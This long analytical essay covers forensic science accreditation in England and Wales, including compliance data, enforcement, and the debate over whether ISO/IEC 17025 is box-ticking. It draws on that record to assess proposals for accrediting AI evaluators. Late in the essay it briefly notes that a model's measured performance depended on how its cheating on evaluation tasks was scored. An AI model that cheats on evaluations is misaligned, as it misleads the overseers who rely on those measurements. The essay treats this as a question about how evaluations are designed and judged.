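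The 2% for technical audio is probably the least informative number in the table. The Code lets organisations show compliance in this activity by following the National Police Chiefs' Council's framework for video evidence instead of gaining accreditation. The Regulator thinks the low figure likely reflects organisations that took this option. Many organisations also did not realise that the Code excludes recordings the police make themselves, such as 999 calls and body-worn video.

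### Why reported validation fell

In the surveys, the share of units working on storage devices that said they had validated their methods fell from 83% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. The decline looks alarming, and it came just as validation became a legal requirement.

The drop from 83% to 62% came mainly from a change in which units responded. In 2023 police forces had typically reported only on their main digital forensic unit. The 2024 survey stressed that they should include every unit doing this work, such as teams of digital media investigators, and the number of responses rose from 58 to 77. If each percentage covers all the responses, the number of units with validated methods seems to have stayed at about 48, and nearly all the additional responses must have come from units without them. The Forensic Science Regulator reports a similar pattern for staff competence, which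 94% of units claimed in 2023 and 74% in 2024. The Regulator's staff found that the 2024 figure for main units alone was just above 90%.

So the main laboratories probably did not get worse. The Regulator found out about work that was already going on elsewhere in police forces, often with weaker controls. It learned this by asking a better question, not through accreditation, because UKAS assesses only the activities and places an organisation puts forward.

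All these answers are self-reported. When the Regulator looked closely at one activity, estimating vehicle speeds from video, it found that units had different ideas of what counted as a validated method, so the 58% may include some that an assessor would reject.

### Enforcement through cooperation

By July 2025 the Regulator had not issued any compliance notices. It did not use its statutory investigation powers in the first year of the Code. In the second year it sent five notices under section 5 of the Act to four parties, requiring them to hand over information. It issued two of these because the files contained sensitive case material and a formal notice gave the organisation a legal basis for sharing it. It issued the other three after attempts to get the information by cooperation had failed. All the investigations were still open at the end of the year.

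This restraint is deliberate. Under its enforcement policy, the Regulator generally treats full use of its legal powers as a last resort and aims to protect a culture in which laboratories report their own mistakes. A laboratory that expected to lose its right to operate whenever it admitted an error would have a strong reason not to report one. There is some evidence that the culture exists. In the year to July 2025, the Regulator received 183 reports of possible quality problems, 77% of them from the organisation responsible, compared with 65 reports in 2016–17, 40% of them self-reported.

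But under the policy, an unaccredited laboratory faces little penalty for carrying on as before. Its declarations of non-compliance were meant to create pressure by giving defence lawyers grounds to challenge its evidence. By July 2024 there had been only a few attempts to exclude evidence on this ground, and none had succeeded. The Forensic Science Regulator expected court backlogs to delay the declarations' effect, so that effect may grow. Even in speed estimation, where no organisation held the required accreditation and some had done badly in proficiency tests, the Regulator gathered information, sometimes using the section 5 powers, and monitored progress instead of issuing compliance notices.

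Lack of resources may be part of the reason. In 2024–25 the Regulator had nine staff and a budget of £944,875 to oversee more than 30 activities across policing, government and the private sector. The office closed 98 referrals that year, just over half as many as it received, and ended the year with 245 open, including 40 from before the Act took effect. Whatever its policy, an office this small could not assemble the evidence for many compliance notices.

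An AI regulator that relied on voluntary reports from evaluators would need a similar balance. The forensic record supports the view that people will report their own errors to a cooperative regulator. It does not show whether the threat of a notice would have made laboratories seek accreditation faster, because the Regulator had not issued any notices.

### Crime-scene work and the quarrel with accreditation

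The regime has struggled with crime-scene examination as well as digital forensics. The Regulator added crime-scene examination to the voluntary codes in 2014 and required accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard, by October 2020. The pandemic pushed the deadline back by a year (Forensic Science Regulator, *Deadline for accreditation of incident scene investigation*, 2020). By 2023 compliance was only 43%, and chief officers and practitioners were complaining that the process did not work well.

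Gary Pugh, the Regulator at the time, surveyed the senior people accountable for this work. All said that the drive for accreditation had made examiners take longer at crime scenes, and 92% said that accreditation introduced unnecessary bureaucracy. Yet 58% said that the process helped them find quality failures that would have affected cases. Judging by the percentages, about 24 people responded. All were responsible for regulated organisations, so the results are better evidence of managers' opinions than of the value of accreditation. Pugh concluded that the concerns were real and that the requirements needed to change.

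Under version 1 of the Code, assessors inspected each of the 149 sites where crime-scene examiners were based, even though all the sites in a force followed the same quality system. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Forensic Science Regulator Draft Code of Practice 2025* (2025) calls this unnecessary replication. Version 2 requires one accreditation for each organisation. It also limits formal validation to the parts of scene work that involve testing, and puts more weight on whether a force has a sound system for ensuring its examiners are competent. The Home Office expected the changes to crime-scene requirements to save the police about £1 million a year.

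After these changes, a certificate based on the old requirements could no longer show that a force complied with the Code, so the Regulator suspended the accreditation requirement from October 2025 until April 2027 to give forces time to adapt. The Regulator considered the changes significant enough to justify this, according to the April minutes of the Incident Examination Specialist Group (IESG, 2025), which advises the Regulator on crime-scene work. The group's members recognised that 18 months might be too short for some forces, but feared that a longer gap would lead forces to stop treating accreditation as a priority. By June 2025, the Metropolitan Police had asked UKAS to let it withdraw voluntarily from its existing crime-scene accreditation (IESG, 2025, June minutes).

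The April 2027 date did not hold either. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator’s Notification* (2026), issued in June of that year, suspended it because many organisations needed more flexibility. The notification sets two milestones instead, but no new date for accreditation. By 6 April 2027, each organisation must have a competence framework for all its sites and all types of crime, covering managing scenes and recovering fingerprints, footwear marks and material for DNA analysis. By 2 October 2027, it must have adopted a risk-based approach to contamination and proportionate note-taking. Reaching a milestone does not count as compliance, and forces must keep declaring non-compliance until they meet the whole Code.

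This may be a sensible way to deal with the most serious risks first. UKAS is still involved, and its *Forensic Science Regulator Code of Practice Version 2* describes the readiness review it has set up for the first milestone. But deadlines for crime-scene accreditation have now moved or disappeared several times, and a force that spent heavily to meet one may wonder whether it should have waited.

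### Who decides what the standard means

The trouble over crime scenes was part of a wider disagreement about who controls accreditation. ISO/IEC 17025 and 17020 are general standards for many kinds of laboratory and inspection body, so someone has to decide what "competent" or "valid" means for a fingerprint bureau. In practice, UKAS often decided this through its assessors and guidance documents, and a laboratory could be bound by a rule that the Regulator had never made.

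In drug-driving cases, for example, laboratories use reference materials of known composition to measure the level of a drug in a driver's blood. Version 1 of the Code had no specific rule about where these materials should come from. To keep their accreditation, however, laboratories had to follow a UKAS guidance document, Lab 51, which required them to get the materials from separate sources where possible. In version 2, the Regulator added a specific rule to the Code and removed Lab 51 from the accreditation process for this activity. Fingerprint bureaux also complained that UKAS had changed the scope of their accreditation, and the Regulator modified the Code's requirements in response.

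Version 2 gives the Code precedence, and the Regulator now decides which international standards apply, how to interpret them for forensic work, what a laboratory's scope of accreditation must include and whether outside guidance is relevant. The Regulator says this was necessary because accreditation had not been aligned with the aim of regulation. The Regulator is accountable to Parliament for risks to criminal justice, whereas UKAS's job is to apply standards consistently across many industries.

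An accreditation scheme for AI evaluators would also have to decide early on who settles the questions that ISO/IEC 17025 leaves open, such as what counts as adequate elicitation and how many attempts a model should get at a task. If no public body with knowledge of AI answered them, the accreditation body's assessors would have to, probably through guidance that few people outside the field would read.

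### Why digital compliance stayed low

The Regulator and Tully give several reasons for the poor record in digital forensics. They overlap, and none is enough on its own.

The most obvious reason for low compliance is the lack of legal force. According to the Forensic Science Regulator, many organisations did not start serious work on accreditation until the statutory requirement took effect. The small firms had told Tully they would wait until then. The latest survey ended less than two years later, and accreditation usually takes several years. Laboratories tend to begin with a small schedule of accreditation, often covering data recovery, and add analysis later. Compliance may therefore rise over the next few surveys without any change in policy.

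But DNA laboratories were already above 90% in 2023, before the Code had any legal force. Most are commercial laboratories, and Tully says large forensic companies pay closer attention to quality because forensic science is their only business. The law also did not have a quick effect in digital forensics. In the 2024 survey, 23 organisations that did specialist video work without the required accreditation had taken none of the listed steps towards it, such as comparing their practice with the Code or applying to UKAS. The Code had been in force for most of that year.

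Accreditation takes three or four years, which accounts for the small change since 2023. But the Regulator gave notice in 2011 that accreditation would become compulsory for digital work, so organisations that started then should have finished long before 2025.

In 2016–17, assessment against the Regulator's codes added about £7,000 to the cost of accreditation for a well-prepared organisation and about £17,000 for a badly prepared one. A police force could afford this, but it might be a large part of a sole trader's annual income, and legal aid rates were falling. The greater burden on a force is the time its staff spend validating methods and writing procedures while they have a backlog of phones to examine. Tully blamed police leaders for giving this work too low a priority and too few resources. Customers have also been slow to reward providers that invested in accreditation. In the 2024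 survey, 62% of units that answered a question about outside suppliers of storage-device work had a formal way of assessing them, but when asked whether the suppliers they used had passed, 23% said no. By then many companies held extensive accreditation for this work, so buyers had alternatives, though some may have needed unusual specialists.

The way police forces organise digital work better explains the compliance record for storage devices. Police forces made up 39 of the 57 organisations that reported this activity in 2025, and the work takes place in many units besides the main laboratory. The main units look reasonably good in their own reports. The others have fewer validated methods and less experience with quality systems, and each force has to bring its scattered units into compliance. A DNA laboratory can control its work much more easily because the work happens in a few rooms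 under one management. The survey found only five organisations doing human DNA analysis.

The standard itself may not suit some tasks. Members of the Regulator's specialist group for digital forensics have discussed how software changes too often, or is too opaque, for traditional validation to be practical. In specialist video, no organisation held accreditation for the analysis tasks in either the 2024 or the 2025 survey. Lack of effort or unwillingness to spend money is unlikely to be the only reason. A pilot scheme for cell site analysis had stalled by 2017 because validation was harder than the participants expected, and the Code did not apply to this activity until October 2025.

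However, many companies have gained accreditation for extracting data from phones and computers, where software changes as fast as in any field. The standard can therefore work for digital methods with a definite output that someone can check. It has had much less success with analysis that depends on an expert's judgement. This record suggests that poor compliance in work on storage devices is mainly due to weak incentives and scattered organisation, although doubts about the standard itself are more credible for specialist analysis.

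Compliance in CCTV recovery, where the Forensic Science Regulator accepts adherence to the police chiefs' framework in place of accreditation, rose from 22% to 59% in two years. Almost 115,000 police staff had completed the basic training course by July 2025, up from about 71,000 a year earlier. CCTV recovery is simpler than most digital forensics, and the Regulator admits that the survey cannot fully capture how well forces follow the framework. Completing a course is also weaker evidence than passing an outside assessment. Still, these results suggest that a lighter requirement may reduce risk more than a demanding one if far more people follow it.

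### A new Regulator and plans for reform

Pugh stepped down in July 2025, and Marc Bailey took over. Bailey came from the medicines regulator, where he had led an overhaul of clinical trial rules that shortened approval times. His decision to replace the crime-scene deadline with milestones is the clearest sign so far of how he intends to work. He also inherited a proposal for a national framework covering some lower-risk digital tasks, such as using kiosks. The specialist group supports the idea in principle but doesn't want it to replace accreditation, and it expects the requirements for laboratory work to stay the same.

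Police reform could bring larger changes. In January 2026 the UK Government published plans for a National Police Service that would eventually take over all national policing responsibilities, and forensics would become one of them. About 20,000 devices are waiting for digital analysis at any time, according to the trade publication Public Sector Executive. The Institute for Government, a think tank, expects national delivery to be more efficient and thinks it could clear a major bottleneck in investigations. A national service could also validate a tool once and supply the results to every force, which would remove much of the duplicated work behind the low compliance figures. But an error in that validation would also affect every force.

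The Regulator's office may not survive in its present form. In December 2025 the Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which ran until February 2026 and proposed a new body to oversee police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* describes the present arrangements as a "patchwork" of regulators. The Forensic Science Regulator told laboratories in December that the new body would probably take on the Regulator's role and that of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. A larger organisation might have the staff to clear the backlog of referrals and pursue laboratories that ignore the Code. But it would also have to oversee facial recognition, which attracts far more public attention than whether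 a police unit has validated its phone software.

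## The case for accrediting AI evaluators in the same way

About two-thirds of work on phones and computers still falls short of the Regulator's Code, which makes the forensic regime awkward to recommend. The case for it rests on what assessors find when they visit laboratories. Gillian Tully, Cohen and colleagues make that case in *Quality Standards for Digital Forensics*, using data from UKAS visits between 2015 and 2019. Tully was the Regulator at the time and one of her co-authors worked for UKAS, so they were defending a scheme they helped to run, but they also had much better data than the critics they were answering.

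### A standard that leaves the method open

The critics thought ISO/IEC 17025 was wrong for digital forensics because tools change quickly and examiners sometimes need a new technique at short notice. One said its validation requirements placed a "near unmanageable" burden on laboratories. Peter Sommer, a digital forensics expert, preferred a "messy" mixture of standards for acquiring data, state-backed certification of individuals, and case-by-case scrutiny by courts.

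Tully and colleagues reply that ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what a laboratory must achieve, but not how. The laboratory may follow detailed technical guidance, such as ISO/IEC 27037 on handling digital evidence, or develop its own procedures.

Two features of the scheme help laboratories keep up with change. First, UKAS examines how a laboratory decides whether a software update needs fresh validation, rather than listing software versions on the schedule of accreditation. A laboratory that makes these decisions well can install updates without waiting for an assessor. Second, the Regulator's codes at the time let a laboratory use a completely new method before gaining accreditation for it, as long as the customer knew beforehand how far the laboratory had validated it.

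An AI evaluator in a similar scheme would not need approval for each new model it tested. The assessor would look at how the evaluator decides whether its existing tasks and elicitation still work on that model. This is a good answer to the complaint that models change faster than standards, but it relies heavily on the evaluator's own procedure for handling change. When UKAS revisited accredited forensic laboratories, several of the validation faults it found were failures to review or justify changes such as software updates.

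### What the assessors found

UKAS carried out 61 initial assessments of digital forensic units, in 30 organisations, between 2015 and the summer of 2018. Its assessors recorded 2,972 faults that a unit had to correct to gain accreditation, an average of 49 per assessment. More than half of the assessments required an extra visit, and 14 ended with no offer of accreditation or a narrower scope than the unit wanted. Accreditation took an average of 19 months from application.

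Roughly a third of the faults concerned quality-system records or procedures that lacked detail, which a sceptic could call paperwork. Another 14% concerned validation. The anonymised examples that Tully and colleagues give are harder to dismiss:

- One unit exported results to an old spreadsheet format that holds only 65,536 rows, so a report on a large extraction could omit much of the data.
- An examiner copying a computer in front of an assessor used the wrong key and started the machine up three times, which can alter the evidence on it.
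- One unit's own validation showed that its software for preventing changes to evidence was not fully fit for purpose, but the unit had tested no alternative and was using no other tool.
- One unit failed a comparison exercise because its copy of the test data did not match the expected result. It had not found the cause, so it could not rule out the same error in real cases.
- A manager who was not technically competent had signed off staff as competent.

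The common problem with validation was that units had tested only the tool, not the whole method. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake if it confirmed that its testing software runs correctly but didn't check whether the task represents the threat.

Readers of these units' reports would have had little chance of spotting such faults, which is the best argument for sending in an assessor. A unit must also correct every mandatory fault, and show evidence that it has, before it gains accreditation, so the process almost guarantees some improvement.

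On 29 later visits to accredited units, the average number of faults was 20, down from 49. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the visits covered only units that had already gained accreditation. The count also gives a wrongly labelled exhibit the same weight as a tool that alters evidence. Twenty faults is still a lot for a unit that has passed. The data do not include how often accredited units got the right answer, or any comparison with units outside the scheme.

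Tully and colleagues admit that accreditation cannot prevent every error and that assessors only sample a unit's work. They had little experience of accrediting interpretation, and no organisation in England and Wales then held accreditation for image comparison. UKAS charged about £4,200 to £16,500 for an initial assessment, but they could not estimate the full cost because they had no reliable figures for the staff time spent on validation and record-keeping, which is probably the larger expense.

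### The American clearinghouse proposal

The proposals for AI are more concerned with independence. The most ambitious American one is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh that the Federation of American Scientists published in September 2026. They object that safety claims about AI rest "entirely" on tests by the company itself or by vendors it selects. They overstate the problem, since METR has tested some models without their developers' involvement and governments run tests too, but companies do choose most of the outside evaluators they cite. The memo's plan has four parts.

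Garcia and Siegel Singh think recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral technical experts, so they want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would instead directly oversee the private firms that audit AI. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and it's not obvious why it would escape the political pressure that agencies face.

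Accreditation would require auditors to meet minimum benchmarks and standards through a formal process. This is the part closest to the forensic regime, since the clearinghouse would do work that UKAS and the Regulator share in England and Wales.

AI companies that opted in would pay a fee to finance a market of accredited auditors, including new entrants. An auditor paid from a common fund depends less on any one company's goodwill. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit. It also suggests that minimum standards for assessors might include strong internal security and a record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

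The clearinghouse would match auditors to audits, so an AI company could not pick its own auditor. Auditors would then have less reason to please a company in the hope of winning its next contract. In the forensic regime, by contrast, police forces choose their own outside laboratories.

### European proposals

The EU's AI Act led to a Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose models. While the Commission's experts were still drafting it, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, written for the European think tank interface, that the code should require outside assessment by default. Under the paper's proposal, a company could claim an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would run "a clear accreditation scheme" covering evaluators' competence,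 independence and integrity.

Soder and Oueslati hope that accreditation would also make AI companies more willing to share confidential information with evaluators. An AI evaluator depends on the company for access, whereas a forensic laboratory already has the phone it needs to examine. They think small firms would benefit too. A start-up building on a large company's model usually has to accept what it is offered, whereas a car maker can demand certificates from its suppliers.

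*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests a less strict version. Public bodies could accredit evaluators after reviewing their internal governance and adherence to certain standards. Accreditation would be an official endorsement, and evaluators without it could keep working. Government institutes could also negotiate access to models on evaluators' behalf.

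### Making assurance a profession

Groves and colleagues, in a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), consider individual practitioners as well as organisations. Nearly all their interviewees wanted some form of accreditation or certification. Interviewees said the work requires technical, legal and risk management knowledge, and that few people would have all three in depth. This is a reason to accredit teams as well as certifying individuals.

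The study recommends certifying people in separate tracks, such as technical testing or legal assessment. This resembles a forensic laboratory's scope of accreditation and suits a field where skills do not transfer easily. One interviewee estimated that 80% of the practices for evaluating AI agents, which act with some autonomy, do not overlap with those for existing generative models.

Groves and colleagues also conclude that accreditation is not a "silver bullet". A credential does not help a client who can't tell whether it is rigorous. Experienced evaluators may see no reason to get certified, in which case a certificate might become a sign of inexperience. A scheme also takes time to develop and could be out of date soon after it opens. One interviewee wanted a scheme general enough to survive fast progress but precise enough to be meaningful, and nobody in the study had worked out how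 to write one. Many interviewees thought their own organisation should do the certifying.

The Center for Democracy and Technology has since sounded more cautious. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

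### Who gains from accreditation

Some of the advocates sell accredited services. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues that two developers could keep the same promise to the White House through assessments of vastly different rigour. She presents accreditation only as another way, where appropriate, to verify an assessor's competence and impartiality, alongside disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessor's work. Three days later Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another security audit firm, made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut.

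Others also have a stake in accreditation. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* is a set of interviews by Fathom, a nonprofit that favours independent verification of AI. In it, Shea Brown says accreditation is the first piece of infrastructure he would build. Brown runs BABL AI, an assurance firm that also trains and certifies auditors. Staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, which would be natural candidates for accreditation, helped write the Oxford memo. UKAS, which would gain work from any British scheme, has set up a consortium on AI with the testing industry's trade body, according to the IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies that has joined the consortium.

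The arguments can still be right despite these interests. Accredited forensic companies found that a firm that spends money on quality can lose business to one that doesn't. But these interests are a reason to ask what the accreditation would cover. If a law simply required "an accredited assessor", a firm accredited only to certify management systems might qualify, while METR might not, because no accreditation scheme exists for its work.

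### Nobody is proposing the forensic model

None of these proposals is modelled on forensic regulation. The Federation of American Scientists compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and company accounts, and Soder and Oueslati compare it with boilers, syringes and large online platforms. The nearest link to forensics is in the study by Groves and colleagues, where one interviewee suggested that UKAS should accredit AI assurance providers in Britain. The study's example of UKAS's work is medical laboratories.

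Financial audit is the most common comparison for AI evaluation. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* reports that some respondents to an earlier US government consultation wanted a version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) discusses a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that supervises American stockbrokers. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, says it expects AI auditors to "act like financial accounting firms".

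Finance has well-developed rules on who may audit whom, and AI evaluators lack such rules. But a financial auditor checks a fixed set of books against common accounting rules, and Fathom concedes that the institutions of older professions would transfer to AI much better than their technical methods. Digital forensics is closer to AI evaluation in its methods, so the forensic model is reasonable to consider, even though its supporters have to make the case for it themselves.

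### The argument and its premises

The argument for accreditation is that clients and regulators can't judge evaluators for themselves, and that evaluators nobody checks will compete by being lenient. Accreditation would let clients and regulators tell competent evaluators from incompetent ones, and a shared standard would let them compare results.

Experience in forensics supports the claim about buyers. Police forces bought digital work from cheap suppliers without checking them properly, and courts rarely made up for the lack of checks. Between 2012 and 2019, 47 digital forensics problems were referred to the Regulator with enough detail to classify, and the Regulator had picked up only two of them from court judgments. Brown says that AI clients also "can't really tell who's legitimate", but he mostly has in mind businesses that use AI. The companies that hire or host evaluators of dangerous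 capabilities are OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, which understand this testing as well as anyone. The public and regulators can't judge these evaluators, and they don't choose them.

Forensics provides much less support for the claim about leniency. Most of the faults UKAS found look like carelessness or weak management, not attempts to please a customer. For AI, the evidence is mainly about incentives. Thurnherr and colleagues note that an evaluator that relies on AI companies for income has a reason to produce favourable results. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, extends the point to evaluators that take no fees. He argues that AEF-1, the standard SecureBio used to review its own report, does not cover pending job offers and cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

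Evaluators do have an incentive to be lenient, but there is little public evidence of how often they give in to it. METR, which depends on companies for access, has publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning about risk. If leniency is the main problem, though, checking technical competence would do little to fix it. Enron and Wirecard, which Soder and Oueslati cite as warnings about conflicts of interest, both had large, fully licensed outside auditors. The clearinghouse's neutral assignment of auditors, which is not drawn from forensics, would address leniency more directly.

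In forensics, accreditation made competence more visible to assessors, who watched examiners work and sometimes refused to accredit them. Customers see much less, because they can read a laboratory's schedule of accreditation but UKAS keeps its findings about individual laboratories confidential. On later visits, UKAS also found accredited units making incorrect or misleading statements about their accreditation. Copying the forensic model would also require a supply of qualified assessors. UKAS recruits its technical assessors from among digital forensics practitioners. The people who could tell whether an evaluator had brought out a model's full ability mostly work for other evaluators, government institutes or the AI companies, so an accreditation body would have to borrow them from the assessed organisation's rivals, partners or clients.

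Forensics gives the least support to the claim that accreditation would make evaluators' results comparable. Brown complains that nobody can compare firms' numbers if every firm devises its own tests. Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 would not by itself solve this, because the standard leaves the method to the laboratory, and two accredited laboratories can use different tests and different pass marks. Tully and colleagues rely on this flexibility to defend the standard, but it also limits comparison. Their suggestions for reducing duplicated work would help more: a common store of test data with known answers, published technical requirements and central testing of tools.

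METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored cheating, and nothing in ISO/IEC 17025 settles which figure is right. To make two evaluators' figures comparable, someone would first have to write a rule for scoring cheating. An accreditation body could then check that both evaluators followed it.

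## The case that accreditation becomes box-ticking

Critics of forensic accreditation would expect accredited AI evaluators to document that they had followed a rule for scoring cheating, but be no better at finding out what a model can do. This is usually called "box-ticking", a term that covers several complaints. Examiners say that paperwork takes time from skilled work, and that ISO/IEC 17025 suits repeated laboratory tests better than open-ended investigation. They also say that software changes faster than anyone can revalidate it, that small providers can't afford accreditation, and that people mistake a certificate for a correct result. Some of these complaints are much better supported by evidence than others.

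### Three routes to assurance

*Accrediting digital forensics* (Sommer, 2018) makes the most developed argument against relying on laboratory accreditation. Sommer had sat on the Regulator's advisory group for digital forensics and had been joint lead assessor for an earlier national register of forensic experts. He starts from the premise that the people who use expert evidence can't evaluate it themselves, and considers three ways to reassure them: accredit the individual expert, accredit the laboratory, or let the courts test the evidence.

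Accrediting the expert makes sense where evidence depends on one person's experience, as interpretation often does, but it is hard to decide what should count towards accreditation. Credentials in digital forensics range from university degrees to certificates for attending a course on a single product, and all go out of date. Sommer asks whether a list of past cases is enough, or whether assessors need to read an expert's reports, as they did for the British register. That register closed because the government had expected it to fund itself and it never did. Registration was voluntary, some candidates thought the £165 fee too high, and the experienced practitioners who assessed them were paid only £40 per assessment. A Dutch register of court experts still uses many of the same ideas.

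Accrediting the laboratory is easier to put into practice. Sommer thinks it works well for DNA, blood and fibres, where senior scientists can design and validate a test that technicians then run many times. He also sees benefits for copying and preserving digital evidence, but expects accreditation to work less well beyond that, because a phone or computer is more like a whole crime scene than a blood sample. Besides knowing that a file is present, a court may want to know how it got there and what it suggests about the owner's intentions.

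In court, an opposing expert can examine the work done in that particular case. If the original report is detailed enough, the expert can follow each step and repeat the tests, which amounts to peer review. But this happens only at or shortly before trial, and much depends on the judge's knowledge. It also requires a competent opposing expert, so someone still has to decide which experts are competent.

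Sommer concludes that no single approach is enough and recommends a "rather messy combination". He would keep formal standards for copying and preserving data, have governments back schemes that recognise individuals, and publish detailed good-practice guides for judges to apply at their discretion. He also points to Cyber Essentials, a British cybersecurity scheme with a cheap self-certified level and a higher level that requires an outside check. He accepts some accreditation but objects to a rigid system that makes it the only criterion, which he fears would keep sound evidence out of court.

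The courts have been a weak check in one respect, since very few of the digital problems that reached the Regulator came from judgments. But Gary Pugh, the former Regulator, gave Sommer some support in his evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 9 December (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). He said that defence experts were a key source of information about unreliable work, because they see in detail what laboratories do. Sometimes they find a fault that makes no difference to the trial but reveals a wider problem in the laboratory.

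### What examiners said in 2017

In early 2017, a few months before the accreditation deadline, Pat Beardmore, Geoff Fellows and Sommer surveyed digital forensics practitioners. Forensic Focus' *Challenges Of ISO 17025 Accreditation* summarises the results. Of the respondents, 65.3% worked in law enforcement, 18.8% worked in specialist firms with permanent staff, and the rest included sole traders. Only 11.4% said their organisation already held accreditation, and almost half said theirs was preparing for it. Opinion was "overwhelmingly negative". Most thought the standard could not cover all their work, and most thought it neither could nor should apply to expert opinion.

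These results are poor evidence of how common such views were. The survey was an online form that people chose whether to fill in, those with a grievance had more reason to do so, and one of the organisers was a prominent critic. Forensic Focus gives percentages but not the number of respondents. Many respondents were also still preparing for accreditation, when the work is heaviest and any benefit has yet to appear.

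Supporters of accreditation have read too much into the survey as well. Merriott, in *ISO 17025 For Digital Forensics*, suggests that opposition may come from fear of the unknown. He cites the 70.8% of respondents who did not know what accreditation cost and the roughly 73% who lacked a well-informed understanding of the standard. But that 73% includes the 47.7% who called their understanding "reasonably good", and examiners have little reason to know what their laboratory budgets for accreditation.

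The written comments are more useful than the percentages, because they describe how accreditation could make work worse.

### Paperwork and skill

One respondent's unit had two people working full time on accreditation, which left two to examine devices. Another had worked in a department that spent, by the respondent's estimate, well over £200,000 on a failed application. The department cut two analyst posts to pay for two quality managers, and most of the remaining analysts completed about 70% as many cases as before. A third said examiners used to follow one piece of evidence to the next but now stopped where the written procedure stopped. Examiners could use an exception for rarely used techniques, but it needed so many approvals that it slowed everything down.

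Nobody can check these accounts, but there is also too little evidence to show that the burden is small. Marc Bailey, the current Regulator, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that many complaints about burden were anecdotal and that he was struggling to find robust evidence, partly because people define "burden" in so many ways. He also had no figures for what police forces spend on compliance or what full compliance would cost them.

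The inquiry behind the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science's *Forensic Science in England and Wales* (2025) criticised the accreditation process as "over-engineered" and disproportionate. When the Lords put this to Matt Gantley, the head of UKAS, he replied that laboratories choose their own management systems, so they are responsible if those systems are bureaucratic. Pugh said some organisations "chase the badge" and either treat accreditation superficially and fail, or build a system that is far too complex.

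This is only partly convincing. A laboratory that can't predict what its assessor will ask for has good reason to document too much, and assessors do seem to differ. When the Digital Forensics Specialist Group (2026), which advises the Regulator, discussed the problem in February, one member said that laboratories put substantial effort into validation, sometimes out of proportion to the risk. Another asked the group to separate problems caused by the standards from problems caused by UKAS's processes, since some standards fit digital forensics badly while other difficulties come from variation between assessments. The group also recognised that some of the forces' concerns were about how to apply the standards in practice.

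These were members' opinions, not findings by the Regulator, but it is useful to separate complaints about the standard from complaints about inconsistent assessors because the remedies differ. The Regulator can change a requirement that does not suit a task, or exempt the task. If two assessors want different things from the same laboratory, rewriting the standard may not help, and UKAS needs to train its assessors or publish clearer expectations. The group made the approach to accreditation its first priority and asked a subgroup to break the complaints down, with help from UKAS where relevant. It was still doing this more than eight years after the first compulsory deadline, which supports the critics' case.

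### Routine tests and open-ended investigation

Sommer made his case to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2018 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2018). Jan Collie, who ran a small forensics company, largely agreed with him, but Mark Stokes, the Metropolitan Police's head of digital forensics and chair of the Regulator's specialist group, did not.

Sommer argued that forensic tools contain hundreds or thousands of pieces of knowledge, most of which people obtained by reverse engineering other companies' products and never tested individually. He called the idea of accrediting such tools "delusional". Stokes answered that a laboratory's accreditation covers its method, not the tool. A method uses only some of a tool's functions, so the laboratory can, for example, enter data with known dates and times and check whether the tool reports them correctly. Collie asked whether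 Stokes would do that for every update of Windows 10, and Stokes replied that a laboratory does not have to test every variable.

The later accreditation record supports Stokes on extraction, but his answer works less well for interpretation. A laboratory can plant a file on a test phone and check that its tool finds it, but it's much harder to test whether an examiner has correctly inferred that the owner knew the file was there. One respondent to the 2017 survey said that challenges in court were always about interpretation and never about procedures or tools. If so, accreditation is strongest on the work that lawyers challenge least. It is still useful there, because if a faulty tool gives the wrong date for a file, an opposing expert who uses the same tool will get the same wrong date and see nothing to challenge.

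Sommer and Stokes also disagreed about giving the Regulator legal powers. Stokes was in favour. Sommer was against it at that point, and predicted a "disaster" if the Regulator forced ISO/IEC 17025 into situations where it did not work. He wanted research into where forensic evidence goes wrong. The problem might be, for instance, an investigator's instructions or a failure to disclose evidence, which accrediting laboratories would not fix.

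Pugh, the Regulator, has since conceded part of the argument. He told the Lords in 2025 that the Code had been written from a laboratory's perspective, and that it was wrong to treat a crime scene as a laboratory. He also thought it would be too onerous to require accreditation of every detective who recovers data from a phone, and wanted regulation tiered by the risk of the task. This is close to Sommer's 2018 proposal, although Pugh would keep accreditation for the specialist units.

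### Software that changes every fortnight

Some phone apps were updating every two weeks by 2018, according to Sommer. Before a laboratory can use a validated tool on a new kind of trace, someone has to discover the trace, publish the finding and build the tool. Sommer had warned in 2009 that strict rules would leave digital evidence at least a year behind the way people use computers.

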